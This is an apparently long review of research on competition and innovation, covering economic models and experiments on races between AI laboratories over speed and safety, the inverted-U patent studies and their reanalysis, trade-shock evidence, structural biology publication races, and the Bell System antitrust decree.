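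UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the other model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less. In his main example, the prize is exactly three times that value. A voluntary pledge by all three would also be unstable, because each would gain by breaking it.

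Full openness would remove the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and finish together, so none could improve its chance of the prize by working faster. The externality would also disappear. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier, but the total hazard rises by only a third as much as if all three sped up. With a shared frontier, its extra work also brings the finish forward by only a third as much. The ratio of benefit to danger is then the same as under a common rule, so the laboratories choose the same slow pace. This resembles the Schumpeterian effect, except that here the slower pace is an advantage.

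In practice, openness would fall short of Gan's version. Laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's version also requires more than the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, which would show a rival a firm's progress but not its findings.

Rules about safety spending alone do much less in Gan's model. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing laboratories would raise their research share to the remaining 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the same safety spending under a common rule. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement among AI companies that requires safety audits but does not limit speed.

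### How far the numbers rest on assumptions

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its figures on judgment. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain laboratories finishing in 18 months, and how much slower the same laboratories would go under a common rule. It cannot show that competition causes laboratories to finish that fast.

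The results are sensitive to these choices. If an early arrival matters half as much for winning the prize, the racing laboratories take 29 months instead of 18. Two laboratories take 28 months, and four or five take 15. The 28-month and 15-month figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

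The method fails when takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months. Laboratories then spend so little time at each dangerous level that hurrying through it greatly reduces their exposure, and no contest strength makes them stop at a 50 per cent research share. At Gan's original contest strength, they race as fast as they can.

It also breaks down when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Laboratories would then spend more than half their computing power on research even with no reward for being early. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but Gan thinks the figure for his model should be higher, because those estimates do not assume development at full speed.

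Perhaps the most important assumption is that time itself makes AI safer. In Gan's example, safety researchers learn at a steady rate even if capability stands still. When he sets this learning to zero, delay only prolongs the danger, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety improves whatever the firms do. If researchers can learn how to control a more capable system only by studying one, a slower race would make AI less safe than these models suggest.

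The common rule is not best for society either. Gan leaves out customers' gains from having better AI sooner, which would favour a shorter delay, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, which would favour a longer one.

### When competition favours caution

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares when competing firms deploy a risky AI system with the timing that would maximise their joint profit. If moving first brings an advantage, a firm may deploy too early, and this is more likely when rivals' technologies are similar. But a firm may also delay so that it can learn from a rival's experience whether the technology is safe, without deploying its own system first. If enough firms do this, too few enter. The outcome depends on whether the first firm to deploy gains more from its head start than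 the others gain from watching it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition for customers can raise spending on safety. Tsoy considers a company that supplies a language model to several firms selling similar products. For example, competing travel agencies might use it in a chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When it does, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer.

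An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agencies as a group gain nothing when a customer moves from one to another, so each would spend less on safety if they were maximising their joint profit. Tsoy's formulas can illustrate this for three competing agencies that do the extra training themselves and whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each agency would use about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

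However, more competition does not always mean more safety. With ten agencies instead of three, each would use about a third less data, because each would have fewer sales over which to recover the cost. Each would still use more than the ten would choose together. By the same standard, the supplier may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy also compares the agencies' spending with the level that would maximise market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus what customers gain from the products. Competing agencies also spend more than this when there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. Neither standard directly counts the harm that accidents do to customers, though Tsoy discusses one that does in an appendix.

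Firms try to take business from their rivals in both Tsoy's model and the race models. In a race, the first firm to arrive wins, and safety work uses time or computing power that could have gone into speed. In Tsoy's market, firms gain nothing by being early, and safer products win customers. Each firm in that market also bears the losses from its own accidents, whereas a catastrophe in the race models destroys careful and careless firms alike. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

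Making firms pay for the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to reverse the result for advanced AI. When each laboratory in Gan's model counts all the hazard its own research adds but can still win the prize by being early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, still more than five times the figure under a common rule. Nor could a court impose that liability afterwards, because a catastrophe on this scale would leave no firm able to pay. An AI company that sells a chatbot while developing a more powerful model faces both kinds of competition, so its customers may push it to make the chatbot safer while its rivals push it to rush the next model.

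## Experiments in which people compete to innovate

The models of races assume that each firm works out its best move. Experiments can test whether people in the same position do so. In industry statistics, the effect of competition on innovation is hard to separate from the effect of innovation on how many competitors survive. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the degree of competition themselves. The first two experiments below vary competition for customers, and the others are races to be first.

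### Level rivals and laggards

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, paired 86 people in Zurich, mostly students. Each pair represented an industry with two firms. In each round, one of the two could buy a chance of moving up one technological step. A 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 50 per cent chance cost 150, and 200 points were worth one Swiss franc. A player who was behind got an extra 30 per cent chance free, to reflect that copying is easier than inventing.

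The leader earned 200 points a round and the laggard earned nothing. The researchers varied only what tied players earned. Without competition they received 100 points each, and with full competition they received nothing, as if they had fought a price war.

| Step gained | Income per round, no competition | Income per round, full competition |
|---|---|---|
| A level player moves ahead | from 100 to 200 | from 0 to 200 |
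| A laggard draws level | from 0 to 100 | from 0 to 0 |

Competition therefore doubles the reward for moving ahead when players are level, an extra incentive economists call the escape-competition effect. For a player who is behind, competition removes the immediate reward for catching up and leaves only the hope of taking the lead later.

Both groups responded as the theory predicts. In games likely to last about ten rounds, level players under full competition bought a chance of success about 10 percentage points higher than level players without competition, a 35 per cent increase. Laggards under full competition bought a chance about 6 points lower than laggards without it, a 20 per cent fall. In games with an 80 per cent chance of ending after each round, level players bought 6 points more and laggards 11 points less.

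Even so, the laggards kept trying to catch up. In a short game with full competition, drawing level was worth only two or three points, because the game would probably end before the laggard could take the lead. A player who cared only about money would have spent nothing, but the laggards on average bought about a 15 per cent chance of drawing level, which costs about 13 points.

In a second experiment, 118 people played 50-round games in which both players started level. The leading firm progressed about 15 per cent further with full competition than with none, reaching an average of 13.5 steps instead of 11.7. Full competition also added about 10 percentage points to the share of the game in which one firm was ahead.

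### More rivals, or fiercer ones

Competition can also increase because more firms enter or because firms compete more fiercely. *Competition and Innovation: An Experimental Investigation* (Darai, Sacco and Schmutzler, 2010) tested both with 272 undergraduates in Zurich. The students played 20 rounds in groups of two or four, with new partners each round. Each student first chose how much to cut the cost of making a product, from 0 to 9. A cut of 2 cost 12 points and a cut of 5 cost 75.

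In some sessions, the firms then chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose, so all of them could make a profit. In others, they chose prices and the firm with the lowest price took every customer, so normally only one could profit. The table shows the average investment per firm in the sessions where students made both decisions, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

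| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Competing on quantity | 2.22 (2.40) | 1.57 (1.69) |
| Competing on price | 3.55 (2.62) | 2.56 (1.27) |

Doubling the number of firms cut each firm's investment by a little under 30 per cent, whichever way they competed. Total investment rose by more than 40 per cent, though much of it paid for the same cost reduction several times. Aghion and colleagues report that Isaac and Reynolds found the same pattern in patent-race experiments in 1988. Loury's model also predicts it.

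The switch to price competition raised investment by about 60 per cent, although theory predicts a fall with four firms. The increase was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, in four-firm sessions where students chose only their investment and the researchers calculated the profits.

In the four-firm price games, students invested about twice the predicted amount and lost money on average in every round. Darai and colleagues suggest that some enjoyed winning, some were confused and some were too optimistic about their rivals. Between 10 and 15 per cent of choices in the price games were investments of 6 or more, for which some smaller investment is always at least as good. Students who set high prices also tended to invest heavily, which fits the optimism explanation. Investment fell over the 20 rounds, so some of the excess may have come from inexperience. If company founders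 are similarly optimistic, fierce competition could bring inventions sooner than the models predict, at their investors' expense.

### Leaders and followers in a race

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran races between two players towards a fixed target. In each round, each player chose no, low or high effort, and the winner of the race took the prize. Effort was highest when the players were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Races that started level wasted more of the prize on duplicated or excessive effort than races that started with a leader, which in theory should have wasted nothing but still wasted some.

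Earlier results are more mixed. According to Kassab and Xie, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model of an uncertain race in 2002 and found that leaders did not invest more than followers. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

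### Safe or unsafe development

None of these experiments let players go faster by accepting danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that finds paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the instructions.

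Each participant played a company racing one other company. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a few points, and 100 points were worth £2.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose safe | Points if the rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

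From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or each received 50 if they were level. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a "setback" that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

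The next table gives a player's expected points when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Player unsafe, rival safe | Player safe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development pays more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the best reply is to match the rival, whether safe or unsafe, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

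Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both groups. The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, which chose it 64 per cent of the time. They ran the three groups on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of this last group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

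The researchers detected no link between participants' attitudes to risk and their choice of unsafe development. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70. The estimates rule out a difference of much more than ten percentage points in the likelihood of choosing unsafe development between those who chose the safest gamble and those who chose the riskiest. But a single gamble is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

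The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, roughly a rise in probability from 46 to 67 per cent. When the researchers allowed each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the estimate for the rival's move was about half as large as in their main analysis and just missed statistical significance. People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

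The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned tests had failed. When they gave position a single effect across all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Falling behind mattered in the expected direction only when they let its effect depend on what both players had just done. Adding up their estimates gives these figures:

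| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. At most, players who had been developing safely became more willing to take risks when they fell behind. Those who were already taking risks did not take more.

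Every participant had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how often people would choose unsafe development without one. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, but their data on how rivals affected each other support this only indirectly.

The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. At 10 per cent risk, the best strategy was to choose unsafe development every time. At 60 per cent, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then copy. Always choosing safe development was never the best strategy. The simulation fits the experiment best when players respond only weakly to their earnings, so it does little to explain why participants behaved as they did.

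### Why laggards might both give up and gamble

In the Zurich and patent-race experiments, laggards tended to spend less, but in the AI race some of them took more risks. This is probably because a laggard in a patent race has to spend money on research and gets nothing back if it loses. In the AI race, unsafe development earns more points immediately and the setback threatens only winners, so a player who expects to lose gives up nothing by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

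A company that falls behind might therefore cut its research budget because success looks unlikely, and also skip safety tests because it has little to lose. None of these experiments lets a player choose both a budget and a level of caution, so this remains a guess.

### From participants to companies

These experiments are good evidence about incentives when people know the payoffs. Aghion and colleagues assigned level and lagging positions at random, so the extra reward for moving ahead must have caused the extra spending in their first experiment. Their results don't show how large the effect would be among companies, because the researchers set the profits themselves.

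The stakes were small, with a £2 prize in the AI race and typical earnings of 30 to 50 francs for students in the Zurich experiments. The Zurich researchers gave participants money at the start to cover any losses, so nobody could go bankrupt. People might be more careful with a company's money, or they might take greater risks for a prize worth billions. None of these researchers compared small stakes with large ones, or students with managers, so we don't know which way this skews the results. Darai and colleagues themselves question whether laboratory experiments can test predictions about the long-term decisions of managers in large firms.

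Two-player games also make it unusually easy to respond to a rival. In the AI race game, each player saw the other's choice, position and accumulated risk after every round. AI companies know less about one another, and each has several rivals to watch. A company that can't see a rival's carelessness might copy it less often, or it might assume the worst and be careless more often.

The AI race experiment also leaves out the main danger in the models of a shared catastrophe, which is that one competitor's accident can harm the others. A setback destroyed only the winner's earnings, so a careful player lost nothing when a careless rival had an accident. Testing those models would require a race in which one player's accident could destroy both players' earnings.

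## Statistical studies of competition and patents across industries

Companies have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and their accounts and patents go back decades. Economists have used these records to compare industries with strong competition to those with weak competition. "Competition" here means rivalry for customers, except in the part on structural biology.

The earliest studies compared industries at a single moment and typically found less innovation where competition was stronger. In the 1990s, studies that followed British firms over time found the opposite. One of them, by Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, used a list of over 4,000 technologically important and commercially successful British innovations, drawn up from surveys of experts. Industries that opened up to imports or became less concentrated went on to produce more innovations.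 Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more, and their stock-market value rose more when they did. This fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a dominant firm has the most to lose if someone else invents first.

### The inverted U

In the published version of *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) allowed for competition to increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of patents per firm, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it, which gave 354 observations.

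The researchers measured competition using the Lerner index, the share of a product's price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts do not report that cost, so the researchers approximated the index by subtracting a firm's capital costs from its operating profit and dividing the result by its sales. A firm with sales of £100 million, an operating profit of £11 million and capital costs of £6 million has an index of 0.05. They averaged the index across all listed firms in the industry and subtracted it from 1. This measure, c, equals 1 under perfect competition and 0.90 when firms' profit after capital costs averages 10% of sales.

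Their preferred estimate is

expected patents = A × e^(387.46c − 204.55c²),

where A differs between industries and years. Allowing A to vary matters because chemical firms, for example, may patent more than textile firms for reasons unrelated to competition. The exponent is largest when c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which corresponds to a profit margin of 5.3 per cent. Patents at any other level, as a fraction of the peak, are e^(−204.55(c − 0.947)²).

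| Competition (c) | Average margin | Patents compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (lowest in the data) | 13% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 64% |
| 0.93 | 7% | 94% |
| 0.947 | 5.3% | 100% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 90% |
| 0.99 (highest in the data) | 1% | 69% |

An industry with a competition score of 0.90 would therefore have about 36 per cent fewer patents than the same industry at the peak. But the median industry scored 0.95, where the curve is almost flat. An industry one standard deviation (0.023) from the peak in either direction would have about 10 per cent fewer patents.

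Because innovation can change competition as well as the reverse, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used reforms that changed competition for other reasons: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market Programme of 1988, and rulings by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The reforms reached industries at different times, such as telecommunications in 1981, 1984 and 1989, and brewing in 1986. The researchers combined the reforms with figures such as imports and productivity in the same industries in France and the United States to separate outside changes in competition from those that innovation might have caused. The curve barely changed, and its peak moved only to 0.940.

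This makes reverse causation less likely, but a reform can still affect innovation directly, for example if a newly privatised company closes a laboratory that the state had paid for.

### Why the curve might rise and then fall

The escape-competition effect, which the Zurich experiment later tested, comes from this study's model. Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. A laggard whose research succeeds draws level with the leader. The leader does no research because, if it moved further ahead, the laggard would automatically copy its previous technology. Competition is weak when level firms collude on price and strong when they undercut each other.

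Let π be the leader's yearly profit as a share of the industry's sales, h the rate at which laggards catch up by free copying, and Δ the fraction of the leader's profit that a level firm gains by moving ahead. Under full collusion Δ is 0.5, and under full competition it is 1. If firms do not discount the future, a level firm's hazard rate of moving ahead is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and the hazard rate that a laggard adds through its own research is

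n₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

A level industry becomes uneven at rate 2n₀, since either firm may succeed, and an uneven one becomes level at rate n₁ + h. In the long run, the share of industries with a leader is therefore 2n₀ / (2n₀ + n₁ + h).

Suppose that π is 4 per cent and h is 10 per cent a year.

| | Full collusion | Peak of the curve | Full competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's profit, % of industry sales | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
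| Level firm's hazard rate | 12.4% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Laggard's hazard rate, including copying | 20.1% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| Share of industries with a leader | 55% | 67% | 71% |
| Steps per industry in a century | 22.2 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

As in the Zurich experiment, competition makes firms that are level with their rivals try harder to innovate, while laggards try less. It also changes how many industries have level firms. When competition is weak, level firms are slow to pull ahead of each other, so more industries stay level and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries contain a discouraged laggard and more competition reduces innovation.

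The rise and fall in this example are tiny compared with those in the British data. The steps also include copying, which would not normally earn a patent, and without it the total falls steadily from 16.6 to 15.8. So the model could explain why there is a peak, but with these figures it does not explain a curve as steep as the one Aghion, Bloom and colleagues estimated.

They tested two further predictions. The model implies that competition should widen the technological gap between firms, and the gap was indeed larger where competition was stronger. They measured it by how far the average firm's productivity fell short of the best in its industry, which was typically about half. They also found that industries with closely matched firms had more patents at every level of competition, and a steeper curve relating patents to competition. The widening gap casts some doubt on the claim that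 rivalry divides power, because it suggests that fierce competition for customers can leave one firm well ahead.

### Is the downward slope real?

The study drew new attention in October 2025, when Aghion and his co-author Peter Howitt shared the Nobel prize in economics. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the researchers had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere even if the data only flatten out. One of his readers fitted such a curve to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100, which never stop rising, and it peaked at about 82. The published graph also showed a cluster of industries with strong competition and many patents, well above the falling part of the curve.

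Gelman then obtained the data and tested the objection in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). The original method, Poisson regression, assumes that patent counts vary no more than random events would. They varied much more, and correcting for this roughly tripled the margin of error in the simplest version of the analysis. With the correction, he found no clear curve when he ignored differences between industries, but the inverted U returned when he allowed for them.

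He also replaced the quadratic with a "hinge", two straight lines that can each slope up or down, joined by a smooth bend. The line beyond the bend sloped downwards in all 4,000 of his simulated estimates, which answers his first objection. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), a short paper he submitted to a journal that December, he put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 per cent.

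That figure assumes the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman thinks the data are too sparse for anyone to find an inverted U by fitting each industry separately, although Aghion, Bloom and colleagues had reported part or all of one in each of the four most inventive industries. There are also few observations at high levels of competition, so the downward part of the curve depends on how patenting was changing in a couple of industries.

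Gelman trusts the patent data less than the curve, partly because furniture makers seemed to hold so many patents. He probably mislabeled the industry. He matched the code numbers in the data to industry names from an American list, but the code he read as furniture stands for chemicals in the British classification of 1980. None of his 17 industry names covers brewing or periodicals, although the original study includes both among the industries affected by reform. The mistake would not change his curves, because he used the codes only to group the data.

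There is reason to doubt that patents are a good measure of innovation. Levine, Lin and colleagues, in *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation*, point out that a patent gives a firm legal protection but also tells its competitors how the invention works. A firm that faces new competitors may therefore change how much it patents without changing how much it invents. Measuring research spending instead would avoid this problem, and Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found an inverted U with that measure too. But few British firms reported their research spending before 1990, and the result was not statistically significant.

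### Other countries and other years

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, also used citation-weighted patents but found a different result among listed manufacturers in the United States, where the relationship between competition and innovation was mildly negative. To isolate the effect of competition, he used exchange rates. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper and American firms face more competition, whether or not they are inventive.

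Hashmi tried to reconcile the British and American results by letting leaders in the model get more than one step ahead of their rivals. The relationship can then be negative or an inverted U, depending on how closely matched the firms are. Both results could be correct if firms were more closely matched in British industries than in American ones, and he found some support for this in the data. He also acknowledged that differences between the samples might explain why the results differ.

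The British result may not hold for the whole period studied. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, used the same data and found that more competition went with more patents up to 1982, but that there was no relationship afterwards. The United States created a specialised court for patent appeals that year, and he connects the change with it. The court could plausibly have affected British firms because the study counted patents they took out in the United States. If a new court can change the relationship, the data partly measure how firms use patent law.

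Griffith and Van Reenen's review lists studies that support the inverted U in France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland, and studies that cast doubt on it, including one on Sweden. A Spanish study found a positive relationship. Its explanation is that lagging firms facing bankruptcy may innovate to survive, which offsets the discouraging effect of competition in the original model. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" but that the average relationship is more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so a sceptic might judge the evidence for the inverted U less favourably.

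Two other studies examine what happens when competition weakens. According to the same review, a 2020 paper by Kang covered all the cartels that American authorities had prosecuted and found more innovation while the cartels operated than after they were suppressed. Kang argues that the extra profits let firms afford to spend more. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) looked at patents that firms received just after two of their competitors announced a merger. These patents gained 2.8 per cent in value on average, and more when the merger was more likely to harm competition. Mergers between firms that did not compete had no such effect.

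The merger study is good evidence that competition reduces what an invention earns, as Schumpeter argued. It provides little evidence about Arrow's replacement effect, because a merger that makes a patent more valuable may also give the merged firm less reason to invent.

### Competition from China

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 suddenly increased competition for Western manufacturers, for reasons largely unrelated to their own research. Two groups of economists used this increase to measure how competition affects patenting and reached opposite conclusions.

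Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in 12 European countries. Firms that faced more Chinese competition cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. Low-technology firms lost the most jobs, so the survivors were also, on average, more innovative. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at competition that followed the removal of import quotas on textiles and clothing. Firms did not choose when the quotas ended, which makes it easier to attribute the changes to competition.

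In the United States, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that firms facing more Chinese imports took out fewer patents. A weak American industry might both attract imports and invent less, so they used the growth of Chinese imports in the same industries in Europe to predict import growth in America. Bloom and three colleagues later applied this method to European firms and still found that Chinese imports increased patenting, so the difference in methods does not explain why the American and European results disagree.

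Both groups of researchers suggest that the inverted U explains the difference between the European and American results. European markets were more fragmented and more heavily regulated in the 1990s, so more competition would have moved them up the curve. American markets were already more competitive, so more competition would have moved them down it.

The inverted-U explanation is neat, but it came after the results. An inverted U can fit a positive effect, a negative one or none at all, depending on where an industry starts. It yields a prediction only if researchers establish the starting point separately, for instance by showing that European industries with thin profit margins responded to Chinese competition as American ones did. Bloom and his later co-authors offer another explanation for the European result. When imports reduce sales of a firm's existing products, some of its skilled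 staff have less to do, and the firm can move them to new products without giving up much other work.

Trade can also speed up invention without affecting competition. Several studies in Griffith and Van Reenen's review found that firms innovate more when their export markets grow, probably because they can spread the cost of research over more sales. Countries that open up to trade usually gain export markets and face more imports at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

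### A race to publish first

Unlike these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, measures the quality of the work itself. It covers structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists in this field compete to publish a structure first because the first team gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality.

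Hill and Stein reasoned that the most promising proteins would attract the most teams, and that fear of being beaten would lead each team to stop work sooner. They found that proteins that looked more important beforehand did draw more competition, and that scientists finished work on them faster and less accurately.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which would also lower quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work was weaker, which suggests that the race to publish first caused much of the haste.

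This is the statistical evidence closest to the choice between speed and safety in models of an AI race. Each team gives up some quality for a better chance of being first, and quality suffers most on the most valuable projects. But the two cases also differ greatly, because these scientists compete for credit rather than profit, and another team can always correct a poor structure by solving it again. Repeating the work would not help if the first failure in an AI race were a catastrophe.

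### From ordinary patents to rare inventions

Most patents protect small improvements. Weighting them by citations gives important ones more influence, but an average over all the firms in an industry is still a poor guide to the rare invention that creates a new industry. Competition could push firms towards quick improvements, raising the number of patents while fewer firms attempt anything ambitious. The experts' list of British innovations is a better guide because it leaves out trivial ones, but its more than 4,000 entries are mainly good products rather than transformative technologies.

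Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied companies already listed on the stock exchange, so their sample leaves out university laboratories and young private firms. Their measure of competition, c, is also misleading for a company that spends heavily on research before it has much to sell. Such a company makes a loss, so its Lerner index is negative and c rises above 1, which implies more competition than perfect competition even if the company has no competitors. Several AI developers have had large losses and only a handful of rivals, so the curve cannot show how competition affects their innovation.

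A generous assumption is that progress towards a transformative technology would slow in the same proportion as patents did in the British data. Work that took ten years at the peak of the curve would then take nearly 16 years in an industry with 10 per cent profit margins, and about 34 years in the least competitive industry. Delays of that length could matter a great deal to people trying to make a technology safe. But the least competitive industry still produced patents at about 30 per cent of the peak rate.

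## Single industries where competition changed: Bell, Intel, disk drives and the human genome

Other economists have studied one industry at a time. One is the telephone industry, which produced the transistor, the tiny electronic switch inside every modern computer. A legal settlement there gave other firms access to the inventions of Bell, a monopoly, but Bell kept its customers. The makers of processors and disk drives compete for customers, while the teams that sequenced the human genome raced to be first.

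### A monopoly that invented the transistor

In the early 1950s, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98 per cent of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85 per cent of the local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on research by another subsidiary, Bell Laboratories. Together these firms made up the Bell System.

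Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, call Bell Laboratories arguably the most innovative industrial laboratory in the world at the time. Its scientists made the first working transistor in 1947 and invented the solar cell and the laser, although the replacement effect would suggest few inventions from a monopolist. In 1950 it employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers.

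Bell's size helps to explain why it paid for basic research. Arrow argued that most firms have little reason to do so, but Bell ran most of the telephone system and could expect a discovery about electricity or materials to be useful somewhere in its business. Its regulators also let it earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to economise on research. However, a federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

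Nobody can know whether several competing telephone companies would have invented the transistor sooner, or at all, but researchers have measured what happened when Bell had to share its inventions.

### Free access to Bell's patents

In January 1949 the United States government sued to break up the Bell System, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. The Department of Defense, which depended on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied against a break-up. The government and Bell settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. Bell stayed whole, but it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

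Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation by counting later patents that cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, the year Bell proposed the licensing terms. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents about 13.5 times a year for every hundred patents. The comparison suggests that the rate would have been 11.5 without the decree, and that the decree therefore raised it by 17 per cent.

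After the decree, small newcomers to patenting, including individual inventors, cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more than they otherwise would have, while everyone else cited them only 6 per cent more. Bell normally preferred to swap patent rights with other companies, and small firms had few to offer in exchange. Four large electrical companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, already had agreements to use Bell's patents and did not cite them more after the decree. The increase elsewhere is therefore unlikely to have come simply from Bell's fields becoming more promising.

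Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, although the lawsuit had aimed to end Bell's hold on telephone equipment. Free patents were of little use to a telephone maker while Bell's operating companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In industries where Bell sold nothing, a newcomer could use the same patents and find customers.

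The researchers also counted all patent applications by other companies, including those that did not cite Bell. From 1955 to 1960, narrow technical fields that contained a Bell patent had about 25 per cent more applications than they would have had without the decree, judging by similar fields with no Bell patent. The gain was 1.4 applications a year per field in telecommunications and 2.7 elsewhere. It began in 1953, before the decree, when companies were starting to use the transistor.

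The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft of the study, reports a 7 per cent increase in citations and a 17 per cent increase in patenting, compared with 17 and 25 per cent in the published version. In that version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) find a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

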